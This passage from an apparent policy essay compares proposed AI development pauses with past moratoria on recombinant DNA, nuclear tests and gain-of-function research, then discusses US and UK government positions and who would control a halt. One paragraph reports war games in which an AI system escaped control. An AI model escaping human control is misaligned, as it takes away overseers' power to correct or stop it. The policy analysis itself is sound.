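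AI resembles recombinant DNA research in 1974 in that researchers themselves raised the alarm and only a small group can do the most advanced work. But the moratorium on recombinant DNA research lasted only about seven months, and most of the scientists depended on public grants rather than sales. They could also plausibly limit the danger by using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. AI researchers have not agreed on a comparable method for containing a superintelligent system.

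The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. They had no formal agreement on inspections. France, which had not joined them, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and carried out more than fifty tests by the end of the year, including the largest bomb ever exploded. The United States resumed within about two weeks.

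The moratorium on nuclear tests is the case closest to an AI race between rival states. Each country could keep preparing tests during the halt, countries outside it could continue testing, and a burst of tests followed when it ended, much like the overhang that critics of an AI pause fear. The effort still had some value, since in 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Scher and colleagues note that the treaty left out underground tests because they were difficult to detect. A training run inside a data centre is far harder to notice than a large explosion in the atmosphere, so an AI treaty would need more intrusive inspections than the 1963 treaty did.

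In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It also asked researchers already doing them to pause voluntarily, and later exempted some projects. It lifted the pause in December 2017, once it had a special review process for judging risky proposals individually. Supporters of a conditional AI pause want roughly the same arrangement. As with AI, the research itself might cause the disaster it was meant to help prevent. But the government controlled that work by withholding money, and it could not do the same to AI companies that raise billions from investors. The pause also didn't cover privately funded laboratories or other countries.

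All three pauses were narrow and temporary, and none required large companies to give up an existing business. Some later arms agreements have lasted much longer. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and has probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired the bomb. For most weapons, limiting the spread to a few extra countries might count as a success, but it would be a failure for a treaty based on the belief that a single superintelligence, built by anyone, could kill everybody.

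### Where governments stand

President Trump has rejected a slowdown. In September 2026 he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. The United States and China also agreed that month to hold a dialogue on AI. Such talks could lead to the confidence-building measures that Scher and colleagues suggest as an early stage, but neither the accord nor the dialogue gives anyone the power to inspect a rival's data centres.

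The British government has gone further in its statements about the danger. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he based the warning on a letter from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. The institute was highly uncertain about its forecast, but it found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

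10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles that Burnham wants countries to accept: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for public benefit. He did not ask for a halt. He hopes to make the principles part of a "Manchester Compact" while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The G20 is a sensible place to begin because it includes both the United States and China. But its leaders will not meet under Britain's presidency until that November, and Burnham said that the world couldn't wait that long.

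Governments may change their minds quickly. Kokotajlo points out that the Trump administration once opposed almost all AI regulation, then used export controls to stop the release of a Claude model. In his group's roughly 100 war games, players representing the United States and China quite often agreed to shut AI down, though usually after a system had escaped control. Players have less to lose than real leaders, so the games are weak evidence that real governments would agree. They do suggest that agreement may come too late to help unless governments have prepared the inspections beforehand.

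### Who would control the halt?

An effective halt would give a few officials considerable power. Under the draft treaty, they could decide what scientists may publish, monitor where former AI researchers work and order companies to switch off their chips. Two governments could veto the coalition's decisions. A ruler could use the same powers to track critics or stop companies that supported an opponent.

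A halt could also protect the firms that are ahead. If nobody may train a new model above the limit, the owners of today's best models keep them and newcomers cannot build equally good ones. Competition might continue through open models and lower prices, but the leading firms would no longer have to fear a better model. Governments could require the leading firms to license their models to competitors, but this would risk spreading models that criminals could misuse.

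Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger of authoritarianism but argue that a race to superintelligence is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology ever made. The United States already inspects nuclear plants, restricts exports and keeps some research secret, so parts of the system would not be new. Scher and colleagues also want their treaty to include narrow legal powers, public reporting and control by more than one country.

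This reply is strong if superintelligence is close, because officials who can switch off chips are less dangerous than a company or a president who commands a superintelligence. It is much weaker if AI is likely to remain a powerful but ordinary technology, since the world would then accept decades of surveillance to prevent a concentration of power that would probably not have happened anyway. The reply also compares a halt only with an unregulated race. A slowdown with published research and outside auditors might prevent much of that concentration without giving officials control over what scientists may study. But it would still need most of the same chip monitoring, and companies could keep working towards superintelligence.
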